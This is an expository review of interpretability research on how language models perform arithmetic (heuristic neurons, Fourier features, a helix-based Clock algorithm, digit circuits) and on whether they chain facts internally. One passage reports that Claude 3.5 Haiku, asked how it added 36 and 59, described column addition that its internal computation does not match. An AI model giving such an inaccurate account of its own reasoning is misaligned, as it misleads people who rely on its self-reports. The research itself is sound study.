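| Addition | Answers from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Addition | Answers with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Subtraction | Two equal numbers | 0 |
| Subtraction | Answers divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Multiplication | Numbers and answers divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |

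The ten numbers that the multiplication neuron promotes most are all multiples of 13. The neuron implements a true fact about multiplication, but not a method for multiplying.

Nikankin and colleagues call neurons like these direct heuristics, because they promote answers that fit the pattern they respond to. Other neurons, which the researchers call indirect heuristics, respond to properties of the individual numbers, and their value vectors often seem to hold information for later layers instead of answers. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 responds when both numbers are below about 100, but the number it promotes most is 922, which can't be their sum. If this neuron helps the model add, it must do so through its effect on later neurons.

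### Matching neurons to rules

From these plots, the researchers identified five types of rule. A neuron may respond to a range of values, a remainder (such as 2 after division by 5), a pattern of digits, or a pair of equal numbers. The fifth type appears in division, where some neurons promote a small set of apparently unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, one rule covers subtractions with answers from 150 to 180, which make up 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions with both numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative answer. For each neuron, the procedure found the 4,216 subtractions on which it added most to the correct answer's score, then counted how many had answers in the range. If at least 60 per cent did (2,530 here), the neuron counted as implementing the rule. One neuron could match several rules.

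By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator implement at least one heuristic. The researchers could not clearly identify the patterns of the others. The percentage depends on a threshold that they chose by manually estimating the errors.

The calculation also helps explain why Nikankin and colleagues reject memorisation. A model that looked up stored answers would need units, or combinations of units, that pick out 226 − 68 in particular. The neurons they describe mostly respond to broad classes of problem, which can include thousands of different subtractions.

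### How weak rules can single out 158

Three of the rules that apply to 226 − 68 are that the answer lies between 150 and 180, the first number is even, and the second number ends in 8. Only the range rule directly favours particular answers. The other two describe the numbers in the question, so they help only if later neurons combine them with other information. For instance, a later neuron could promote answers that end in 8 when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8.

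The table below shows how several direct rules might add up. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of these types, but the votes are invented, and a real prompt involves many more neurons.

| Rule (votes invented) | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is from 150 to 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
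| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

No single rule picks out 158. Each of the other answers satisfies at least two rules, but only 158 satisfies all four.

158 wins by only one vote, but the network converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a small lead in score can produce a large lead in probability. If the vote totals were the scores and these were the only five possible answers, 158 would have a probability of about 59 per cent. If the model had three neurons for each rule instead of one, all the totals would triple and the probability would rise to about 95 per cent. Many weak, overlapping rules can therefore give one answer a high probability.

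The effect of removing a rule depends on the other candidate answers. 158 would keep its lead without the rule for even answers, because all five candidates are even, but it would tie with 168 without the rule for the tens digit.

### Removing the heuristics

Sorting the neurons only describes them, and the model could still depend on something else for its answers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed neurons in two experiments for which the bag-of-heuristics account makes fairly specific predictions.

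In one test, they set all the neurons for a given heuristic to zero, then measured the model's accuracy on 100 problems to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it does not. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the problems to which the heuristic applies. The average drop was 29 per cent, from an initial accuracy of 95 per cent.

The damage was concentrated in one class of problems, but the model still answered most of them correctly, presumably because other rules supported the right answer. We would expect this partial loss from a bag of heuristics. Damage to an essential part of a single subtraction procedure should affect subtractions of every kind, while losing one stored answer should affect only one problem. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that many heuristics have gaps. A neuron may respond to most problems with an even first number but not all, so the model can't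 have depended on it for the rest.

In the other experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that apply to each problem's two numbers and correct answer. They then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics, up to a set number, and checked whether the model's answer changed. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that don't apply to the problem.

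This is probably the best evidence in the paper. The heuristics describe general patterns, but they let the researchers predict which neurons a particular problem would need. The comparison isn't quite even, since the relevant neurons were the clearest examples of their heuristics and the others were chosen at random. Some of the difference could therefore come from the relevant neurons having a stronger effect on arithmetic in general. It would be surprising if this explained the whole difference, because both groups came from the small set of neurons that the researchers had already found to be important.

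The result held in all four models. The effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J, and the researchers suggest that the larger model may have a more sophisticated set of heuristics. There was no sign that Llama3-70B had replaced the heuristics with a proper algorithm, even though it has nearly nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B.

### Why some answers are wrong

If the model relies on a bag of heuristics, it could get a problem wrong because it has too few rules for it, or because it has enough rules but they don't support the right answer strongly enough. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong.

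They found no evidence that the model lacked rules for the problems it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to those problems than to the ones it got right. They then added up how much the heuristic neurons contributed to the correct answer's score, based on how strongly each neuron responded and how much its value vector promoted that answer. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. They conclude that errors come mainly from weak support for the correct answer.

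This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The difference was slight, and the measure leaves out support for wrong answers. In the invented example, 158 would lose if two of its votes disappeared, but it would also lose if 168 gained two.

If the model's errors come from several rules responding a little too weakly at once, they could occur on problems that look just like those it gets right. A high score on a sample would then be a good estimate of overall accuracy on similar problems, but it would not tell us which individual answers to trust. If the errors came from missing rules, we could hope to find the kinds of problems the rules don't cover and distrust the model only there.

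### Whether an algorithm came first

The heuristics in a finished model may have replaced an earlier mechanism, or an earlier mechanism may still contribute to its answers. Nikankin and colleagues investigated this in Pythia-6.9B because its developers have published checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved throughout training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

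The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually, with some already in place at the earliest checkpoint. Each checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that later stopped acting as heuristics, but these were less important. The neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint.

The researchers then repeated the removal experiment at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered problems for each operator. They removed 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer that belonged to heuristics relevant to the problem. This reduced accuracy much more than removing random heuristic neurons, even early in training, and removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. If a separate mechanism could do arithmetic without the heuristics, the model should still have answered some problems correctly. In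 their summary of the work, Nikankin and colleagues say the result makes a separate, algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

Pythia is limited as evidence because it is poor at arithmetic. Step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint at which it did arithmetic well by its own standards, but even the finished model gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. It may not be good enough to have developed a better method. Researchers have found exact algorithms, including trigonometric ones, in small models that learned only modular addition, so a neural network can learn one. The Llama models do arithmetic well, but the study had no comparable series of checkpoints for them.

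### Neither an algorithm nor memorisation

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models do arithmetic by combining many memorised rules, a mechanism somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. Such a model can generalise to new problems, but its combined rules are not guaranteed to give the right answer every time.

They also suggest that improving arithmetic in such a model may require fundamental changes to training or architecture. Steering, for example, could strengthen an existing procedure, but if the model has no procedure for subtraction, there is none to strengthen. They speculate that models settle on simple strategies early in training and then keep reinforcing them, and they leave open whether a different training method could prevent this.

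All four models represent a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that had to read and write one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that analyzing such a model in a similar way could lead to different conclusions. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small exploratory analysis, that some of the heuristic neurons may be parts of digit-by-digit circuits even in models with multi-digit tokens. Nikankin and colleagues also used only bare equations as prompts, though Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) have since applied a similar method to word problems and code in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

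Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, offer separate support for the view that models learn shortcuts. The models they studied quickly learned to get the first and last digits right when multiplying longer numbers, but struggled with the digits in the middle.

An example such as 47 × 38 = 1,786 shows why. The last digit depends only on the 7 and the 8, so a model can learn it from a small table of digit pairs. The leading digits of the two numbers are a fairly good guide to the first digit of the answer. But the middle digits depend on all four input digits and on the carries between columns. Deng and colleagues measured how well the simplest shortcuts, which map a few input digits to one output digit, would predict each digit of the answer. The models' accuracy followed the same pattern. They conclude that models learn easy shortcuts first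 and then add more complicated ones, without ever learning the algorithm for multiplication.

This suggests that multi-digit tokens are not the only reason models use shortcuts. However, a model that applied the school method unreliably might also do worst on the middle digits, which involve more products to add and more carries. The accuracy pattern is therefore less direct evidence of heuristics than the results of removing neurons.

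### The same claim about a board game

Another group reached a similar conclusion about a much smaller network. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained on sequences of random legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of enemy pieces by trapping them between two of their own. It predicts legal moves with very few errors, although nobody gave it the rules. Probes can also read off which side holds each square, and changing this internal board changes the moves the network predicts.

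The network therefore seems to represent the board, but this doesn't show how it works out who holds each square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin and colleagues, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It can also be wrong, because the neuron responds even if one of the pieces on B4 and C4 belongs to the other side. In those cases, the network settles on the correct board only in later layers.

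The rules for choosing moves are similar. There are 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a particular move legal. For 75 per cent of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that responds to the arrangement with almost no misses or false alarms. Often the same neuron also responds to other arrangements that make that move legal. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the relevant move by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other moves. An effect this small is expected if many rules contribute to each prediction. The researchers describe the bag of heuristics as their best guess and say they cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside it.

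*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same authors, tested how much of the network such rules can explain. The researchers used decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about squares and recent moves. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation. Singh and colleagues think the remaining neurons probably take part in computations that are more distributed or don't follow rules of this kind.

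They also removed the neurons that respond to one arrangement of pieces, then compared moves that this arrangement made legal with moves to the same square that another arrangement made legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the cases that depended on the first arrangement, against 0.8 per cent of the others. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most cases the network still gave the move some probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, also reports what its author considers mild evidence against the idea of single-neuron rules.

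Heuristics that OthelloGPT can apply in parallel may also be close to the best solution available to it. One commenter on the original post noted that the obvious way to work out the board is to go through the moves in order, which can take up to 60 steps, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers.

Nikankin and colleagues regard arithmetic as a more revealing case than Othello. An Othello board has a fixed number of squares and a limited number of arrangements that matter, so a large enough set of local rules can predict legal moves reliably. In arithmetic, there is no largest number, and no heuristic is likely to work for every possible result. If language models use heuristics even for arithmetic, where a general procedure would be much more useful, they rely on heuristics more than the Othello result would suggest.

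The contrast is weaker for the problems the researchers used. Each has two numbers from 0 to 300 and an answer that fits in one token, so this task is also finite, and a large enough bag of heuristics could in principle solve all of it. Llama3-8B comes fairly close to solving all the addition and subtraction problems. For longer numbers, a model has to produce the answer over several tokens, and the study does not show whether it would use the same rules, combine them more systematically or do something else.

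## Whether the arithmetic heuristics add up to an algorithm

Many of the rules in the bag of heuristics concern either the rough size of the answer or its remainder after division by a small number. Together, these two kinds of rule closely resemble a method for estimating the size of the answer and then working out its last digit exactly. On this rival reading, the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are the observable part of an orderly computation.

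Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They argue that three mid-sized models add numbers by combining angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The heuristics study examined largely the same networks. It also included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and its Llama3-8B is a close relative of the third model, Llama3.1-8B.

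### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) presented a forerunner of this idea in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They further trained GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.7 per cent of a held-out set correctly.

They used the logit lens to see which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was seldom correct but was often within 10 of the correct one. Some layers raised the scores of all the numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder, such as the even numbers at layer 33.

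Fourier analysis describes both kinds of layer in the same terms, by breaking a pattern of scores into waves. A wave with a period of 2 can peak at every even number, and one with a period of 10 can peak at 98, 108, 118 and so on. A wave with a period of 520 has one broad peak across the whole range. The model can't place that broad peak exactly at 108, but the short waves distinguish 108 from its neighbours. In this example, the five strongest waves were enough to single out the answer. Zhou and colleagues call the parts of the model's activity that carry such waves "Fourier features".

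They filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured accuracy again to test whether the model depends on them.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fitted this account. With the long waves removed from the MLPs, the model tended to get the last digit right but be off by 10, 50 or 100. With the short waves removed from attention, it was off by less than 6.

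Much of this seems to depend on how models learn to represent numbers during ordinary training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy and showed no Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54 per cent from scratch. When they gave it the number vectors from the pre-trained model and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

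Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without any extra training on addition, using prompts with four worked examples. This makes it less likely that the extra training produced the mechanism. They also report that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got sums wrong, the error was always a multiple of 10. That is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a model that used column addition and failed to carry would make the same errors.

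### Numbers on a helix

Imagine a spiral staircase with ten steps to each turn. A number's height on the staircase gives its size and its position around the turn gives its last digit, so 46 is directly above 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models represent numbers in roughly this way, except that four circles of different sizes share the same vertical line. They call the shape a generalised helix and write it as

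helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activity, that turns those nine numbers into a vector in the residual stream.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the periods 2, 5 and 10 through a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activity on the numbers from 0 to 359. The analysis is fragile, since the peak at 2 disappears when one more number is included. They chose the period 100 partly because it was prominent and partly because we count in tens. They acknowledge that the Fourier analysis is preliminary and rely on causal tests to support their claims.

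The main test uses activation patching, which copies the model's activity on a sum with the right first number into its run on a sum with the wrong first number. This should raise the score of the right answer. The test can then be repeated with the helix's approximation in place of the real activity. If the score rises nearly as much, the approximation keeps most of the information that the model uses.

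They compared the helix with two other approximations of the same size, a polynomial and the first nine principal components (the directions along which the activity varies most). Principal components are a demanding comparison because they can capture whatever structure is there without assuming a shape. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

| Task | Real activity | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
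|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered about 86 per cent of the effect of the real activity, compared with 73 per cent for the principal components. Because a formula with enough waves can fit many things, the researchers also fitted a helix to the same numbers in a shuffled order, and it had no causal effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat the principal components on the remaining 20 per cent. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activity damaged addition about as much as removing all the activity at that position.

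The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models' representation of numbers probably has further structure that these tasks use. The evidence for the helix is strong for addition and subtraction but much weaker for multiplication and division, which make up half of the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

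### Adding by turning a dial

Once numbers are positions on circles, adding them means adding their angles. Researchers first found this method, the Clock algorithm, in tiny networks that had learned only modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do. If x and y are the angles of the two numbers on one of the circles, then

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

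For example, the last digit of 36 + 59 can be found on the circle with a period of 10, where each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Putting their sines and cosines into the two identities gives a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the point at 180 degrees. That is five units round the circle, so the answer ends in 5.

The other circles work in the same way. On the circle of 2, an even number plus an odd one gives an odd answer. On the circle of 5, the remainders 1 and 4 add up to 5, which has the same position as 0. On the circle of 100, 129.6 degrees plus 212.4 degrees makes 342 degrees, the position of 95. 95 and 195 share a position on that circle but have different positions along the straight part of the helix.

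Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the small circles protect against noise, even though the circle of 100 already gives 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, whereas neighbouring last digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10. They also tried adding numbers along the best straight line through GPT-J's representations. The line fitted almost perfectly, but for sums up to about 100 this method got fewer than 20 per cent right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent.

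In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they describe four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at its own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

A few attention heads help with the last two stages. In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that attention performed most of the remainder computation.

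The evidence for the last two stages comes from patching at the final position. At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b preserved the model's answer better than 27 principal components did. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the outputs increasingly resembled this helix and affected the answer mainly through later layers. From MLP 19 onwards, the resemblance weakened and more of the effect went straight to the output. The inputs also changed at layer 19. Important neurons before it depended mainly on a and b separately, and those after it depended mainly on a + b.

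The helix for a + b is an intermediate result, as Texas was on the Dallas prompt. The model builds the helix in one group of layers and uses it in another. This is the biggest difference from a bag of independent rules, which would not need an intermediate result.

### The step nobody has isolated

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs take in the helices for a and b and produce the helix for a + b, but they don't show how the MLPs compute it. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this computation.

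This gap matters because the identities require multiplication. The residual stream adds vectors, so copying both helices to the same position gives cos x + cos y, while the identity needs cos x × cos y. The MLPs must compute something equivalent to the product. They could do so with one uniform operation, or with many neurons that each handle a patch of number pairs and together produce roughly the right helix. The second would be a bag of heuristics inside the Clock. Other mechanisms are also possible. Even in one-layer networks, researchers have found an alternative to the Clock, the "Pizza" algorithm, which computes the angle for the sum differently.

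The results are also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition. It scored 98 per cent on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, against 80.5 per cent for GPT-J and 77.2 per cent for Pythia-6.9B. The helix fits individual numbers well in all three, but the helix for a + b has less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs have a more complicated design. They didn't investigate further, and they studied individual components only in GPT-J.

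GPT-J's mistakes do support the account. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. A simplified calculation shows why the Clock would produce such errors. Suppose the model scores each candidate by how well it matches the correct position on each of the four circles, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite side. For 36 + 59, the answer 95 scores 4.00. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 both score 3.81, because they match exactly on three circles and are only slightly off on the fourth. A little noise could therefore make the model answer 85 but would rarely make it answer 94.

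Forgetting to carry would also turn 95 into 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation and found that errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the model's scores rise and fall with a period of 10, and the excess of low answers to a general bias towards smaller numbers.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

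An attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" gives a third picture. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the sum into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this promotes answers ending in 5.

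The estimate is off by 3, but it is close enough, because 95 is the only number within 4 of 92 (88 to 96) that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate and the last digit together put the answer in the nineties.

Interventions confirmed that the two paths are fairly separate. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, but by the same logic the answer should have been 92, from 6 plus 6, so the exact digits support only limited conclusions.

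Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is column addition, which doesn't match the graph. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The model was right that it combines 6 and 9, but the relevant features supply only the final 5, and nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1.

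Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but it learned to do sums because training strengthened whatever internal mechanism produced the right answer. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it does the arithmetic, even when it fluently describes column addition.

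### Whether the heuristics follow from the helix

The table compares the three accounts of 36 + 59. The rules in the second column are illustrative examples of the types Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Part of the task | Bag of heuristics | Clock | Haiku's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Neurons for ranges such as 90 to 110 | The straight line and the circle of 100 | An estimate near 92 |
| Last digit | Neurons for odd answers and for answers ending in 5 | The circles of 2, 5 and 10 | 6 and 9 give a final 5 |
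| Combination | 95 fits the most rules | Later MLPs turn the helix for 95 into scores | Both paths promote 95 |

In all three accounts, the model combines rough information about size with exact information about remainders, and it never carries a 1. To some extent, the accounts describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 from the helix for a + b will respond to answers with a particular last digit, one that reads the circle of 2 will respond to odd answers or to even ones, and one that reads the circle of 100 will respond to a band of neighbouring answers. Someone who plotted these neurons one at a time would see remainder rules and range rules.

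Kantamneni and Tegmark have direct evidence that this happens in GPT-J. They took the 4,587 neurons that mattered most for addition, about 1 per cent of the total, and fitted each one's input with a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. When they used the fitted inputs and set all other neurons to their average values, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs. The helix therefore explains most of what these neurons do in addition, though the remaining quarter may come from other rules.

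The removal experiments in the heuristics study can't distinguish between the two interpretations. Deleting the neurons for one heuristic mainly hurt performance on the problems it covers, which we would expect whether the neurons implement independent rules or each read one part of a shared helix.

Other heuristics don't follow from the helix in any simple way. For example, the neurons for multiples of 13 and for answers divisible by 8 don't match any of the helix's periods.

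Neither paper was written to refute the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the heuristics paper as claiming that models use neuron-level heuristics "rather than a definite algorithm". They also cite its plots of Llama3-8B neurons, which show different patterns from those they found in GPT-J, as a sign that Llama works differently. This is a considerable concession, because the heuristics paper is mainly about Llama3-8B.

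Nikankin and colleagues wrote before the helix paper, but their comments on Zhou and colleagues suggest how they could reply to it. They accept that Fourier features are significant but call them "only a partial view", because arithmetic also depends on many other features and on heuristics that use the Fourier features. They also point out that Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a model with extra training on addition, which isn't true of the models in the helix paper. The objection that Fourier features are only part of the explanation still applies, and the helix's poor results on multiplication and division support it.

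### Carrying and longer numbers

An algorithm should work on numbers that weren't in the model's training data. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer some evidence that a new number would have a sensible place in the representation. They fitted a circle with a period of 100 using only numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This shows that the representation is smooth, but not that the model can add numbers that were missing from its training data.

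High accuracy on unseen sums doesn't show whether a model uses an algorithm either, because a bag of heuristics can also answer new sums. The GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch got 94 per cent of held-out sums right without Fourier features.

The evidence for the Clock doesn't show that it works beyond two digits. The helix results cover numbers up to 99, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take to mean that the model stores three-digit numbers differently. GPT-J also has single tokens only for numbers up to about 360. For larger numbers, a model has to combine several tokens, which the researchers say would require further algorithms.

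*Modular Arithmetic* reports results for three-digit numbers that look more like the school method. The researchers searched for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in just one column, then copied that activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 makes 578 and 261 + 512 makes 773. Copying the activity of the units neurons from the second sum into the first changed the answer to 573, which has the second answer's last digit and the first answer's other digits.

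In Llama3-8B, copying the hundreds neurons changed the top answer to exactly the predicted hybrid in 68.5 per cent of additions, compared with 51 per cent for units and 33 per cent for tens. The rates were lower in Llama3-70B, between 15 and 33.5 per cent. Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, had separate circuits for each column, as did the models with multi-digit tokens. Nikankin and colleagues had suggested that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently from those they studied, but it did not differ in this respect.

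The circuits are not very selective. In Llama3-8B, about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of them, whereas about 1.5 per cent were enough in the heuristics study. The circuits also fit the Clock fairly well, since a circle with period 10 represents the units digit and one with period 100 represents the last two digits together. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare decimal digits to a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

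The main experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* use only sums with no carrying, so each column can be added separately. If a model did that with 36 + 59, it would answer 85 instead of 95, because the tens digit also depends on the units column. *Modular Arithmetic* argues, from a supplementary experiment on Llama3-8B, that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. For numbers of two or three digits, an estimate of the answer's size could replace carrying, as it does in Haiku. This would not work for ten-digit numbers, because the estimate would have to be accurate to within a few units in several billion.

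### What would count as an algorithm

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues take Llama3-8B's errors as a sign that it lacks a robust algorithm, but errors alone can't establish this. A person who sometimes makes mistakes in column addition is still using an algorithm, and a noisy version of the Clock algorithm would get some sums wrong even though the underlying mathematics is exact.

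The approximate step is also a weak reason to deny that the method is an algorithm. If the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, choosing the nearest number with the right last digit always gives the correct answer. Looking up the sum of 6 and 9 in a table is no objection either, since column addition also depends on memorised sums of single digits.

How the model makes the estimate matters more. A uniform operation, such as adding two positions along a line, would apply to every pair of numbers within its range. Haiku's graph instead contains a feature for numbers near 36 plus numbers near 60, and the model presumably needs many more like it to cover other sums. If training left some of these features missing or weak, the estimate would fail for those sums and the answer would be wrong. GPT-J might have the same weakness, since nobody knows whether its MLPs 14 to 18 combine angles by one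 operation or piece by piece.

For sums of two small numbers, the evidence suggests a more orderly method than a set of unrelated rules. In GPT-J, at least, the rules share a representation of the numbers, and the model builds a representation of the answer before reading it out. It is reasonable to call this an algorithm if the word includes methods that work within a limited range and sometimes fail. But calling it one gives no reason to expect correct answers on much longer sums, and heuristics remain the main explanation for multiplication, where the helix explains least and Llama3-8B makes the most mistakes.

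## Whether models chain facts when no shortcut is available

Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by first identifying the state as Texas, but this is only one well-known pair of facts, and the model also had a shortcut. A model with a general ability to combine facts should be able to do so with any pair it knows, including pairs that nobody has connected in writing.

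Researchers test whether models chain facts by asking questions that combine two or more known facts, or hops, and require an immediate answer. In a systematic test from October 2026, leading open models answered about a third to two-thirds of two-hop questions from memory, and very few questions with four or more hops. One new commercial model may do considerably better.

### Ruling out shortcuts

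Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. But a model could produce her name without first identifying Lennon. It might have learned to associate her with the song directly, since articles about the song often mention her, or it might favour her as a well-known musician's wife.

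To catch these cases, Biran and colleagues gave each model two cut-down versions of the question. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is just naming a popular person. "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out how the song and the singer are related, so the same answer would suggest a direct association. If a model answered either version correctly, they dropped the question for that model. They counted a failure on the full question only if the model could complete both single facts, "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is".

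The dataset started with 82,020 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the cut-down versions ruled out 10 to 14 per cent of them, depending on the model. The Imagine question could easily be one of those, since many texts mention the song and Yoko Ono together.

These filters miss some shortcuts. A model that had memorised the full question with its answer might fail on both cut-down versions and so pass the filters. Researchers could search the training text for such answers, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that filtering documents on that scale is hard. The paper also cites work by Yang and colleagues, who found that memorised answers to whole questions can explain much, though not all, of models' success without written reasoning.

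A cleaner test uses invented people. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct (trained it a little further) on made-up facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about real properties of Nadia's favourite language, such as who created it. The model may already have learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no text connects him with Nadia, so it can name him only by combining the two facts.

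The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts and 63 types of question. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and knew the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required combining the two. That is well above chance, but just under a third of the rate expected if it had always combined the facts it knew. Because memorisation can't explain the result, it is strong evidence that a language model can combine facts inside a forward pass.

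### Why the second fact may come too late

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, which limits how it can combine facts. Suppose, as Balesni and colleagues do, that a model identifies the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 but stores the fact about John Lennon's wife in layer 10. Layer 10 has already run by the time the model identifies Lennon, so the model can't look up his wife in the same forward pass. If it writes "John Lennon" down, the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and layer 10 can then use it.

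Biran and colleagues looked for this sequence in six open models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They used Patchscopes, which copies the model's internal vector at one word into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the description of the vector at "Imagine" named John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present. They looked for Yoko Ono the same way at the last word of the question. To find out when information moved between the two positions, they combined these readings with a test that blocked attention between them, seven layers at a time.

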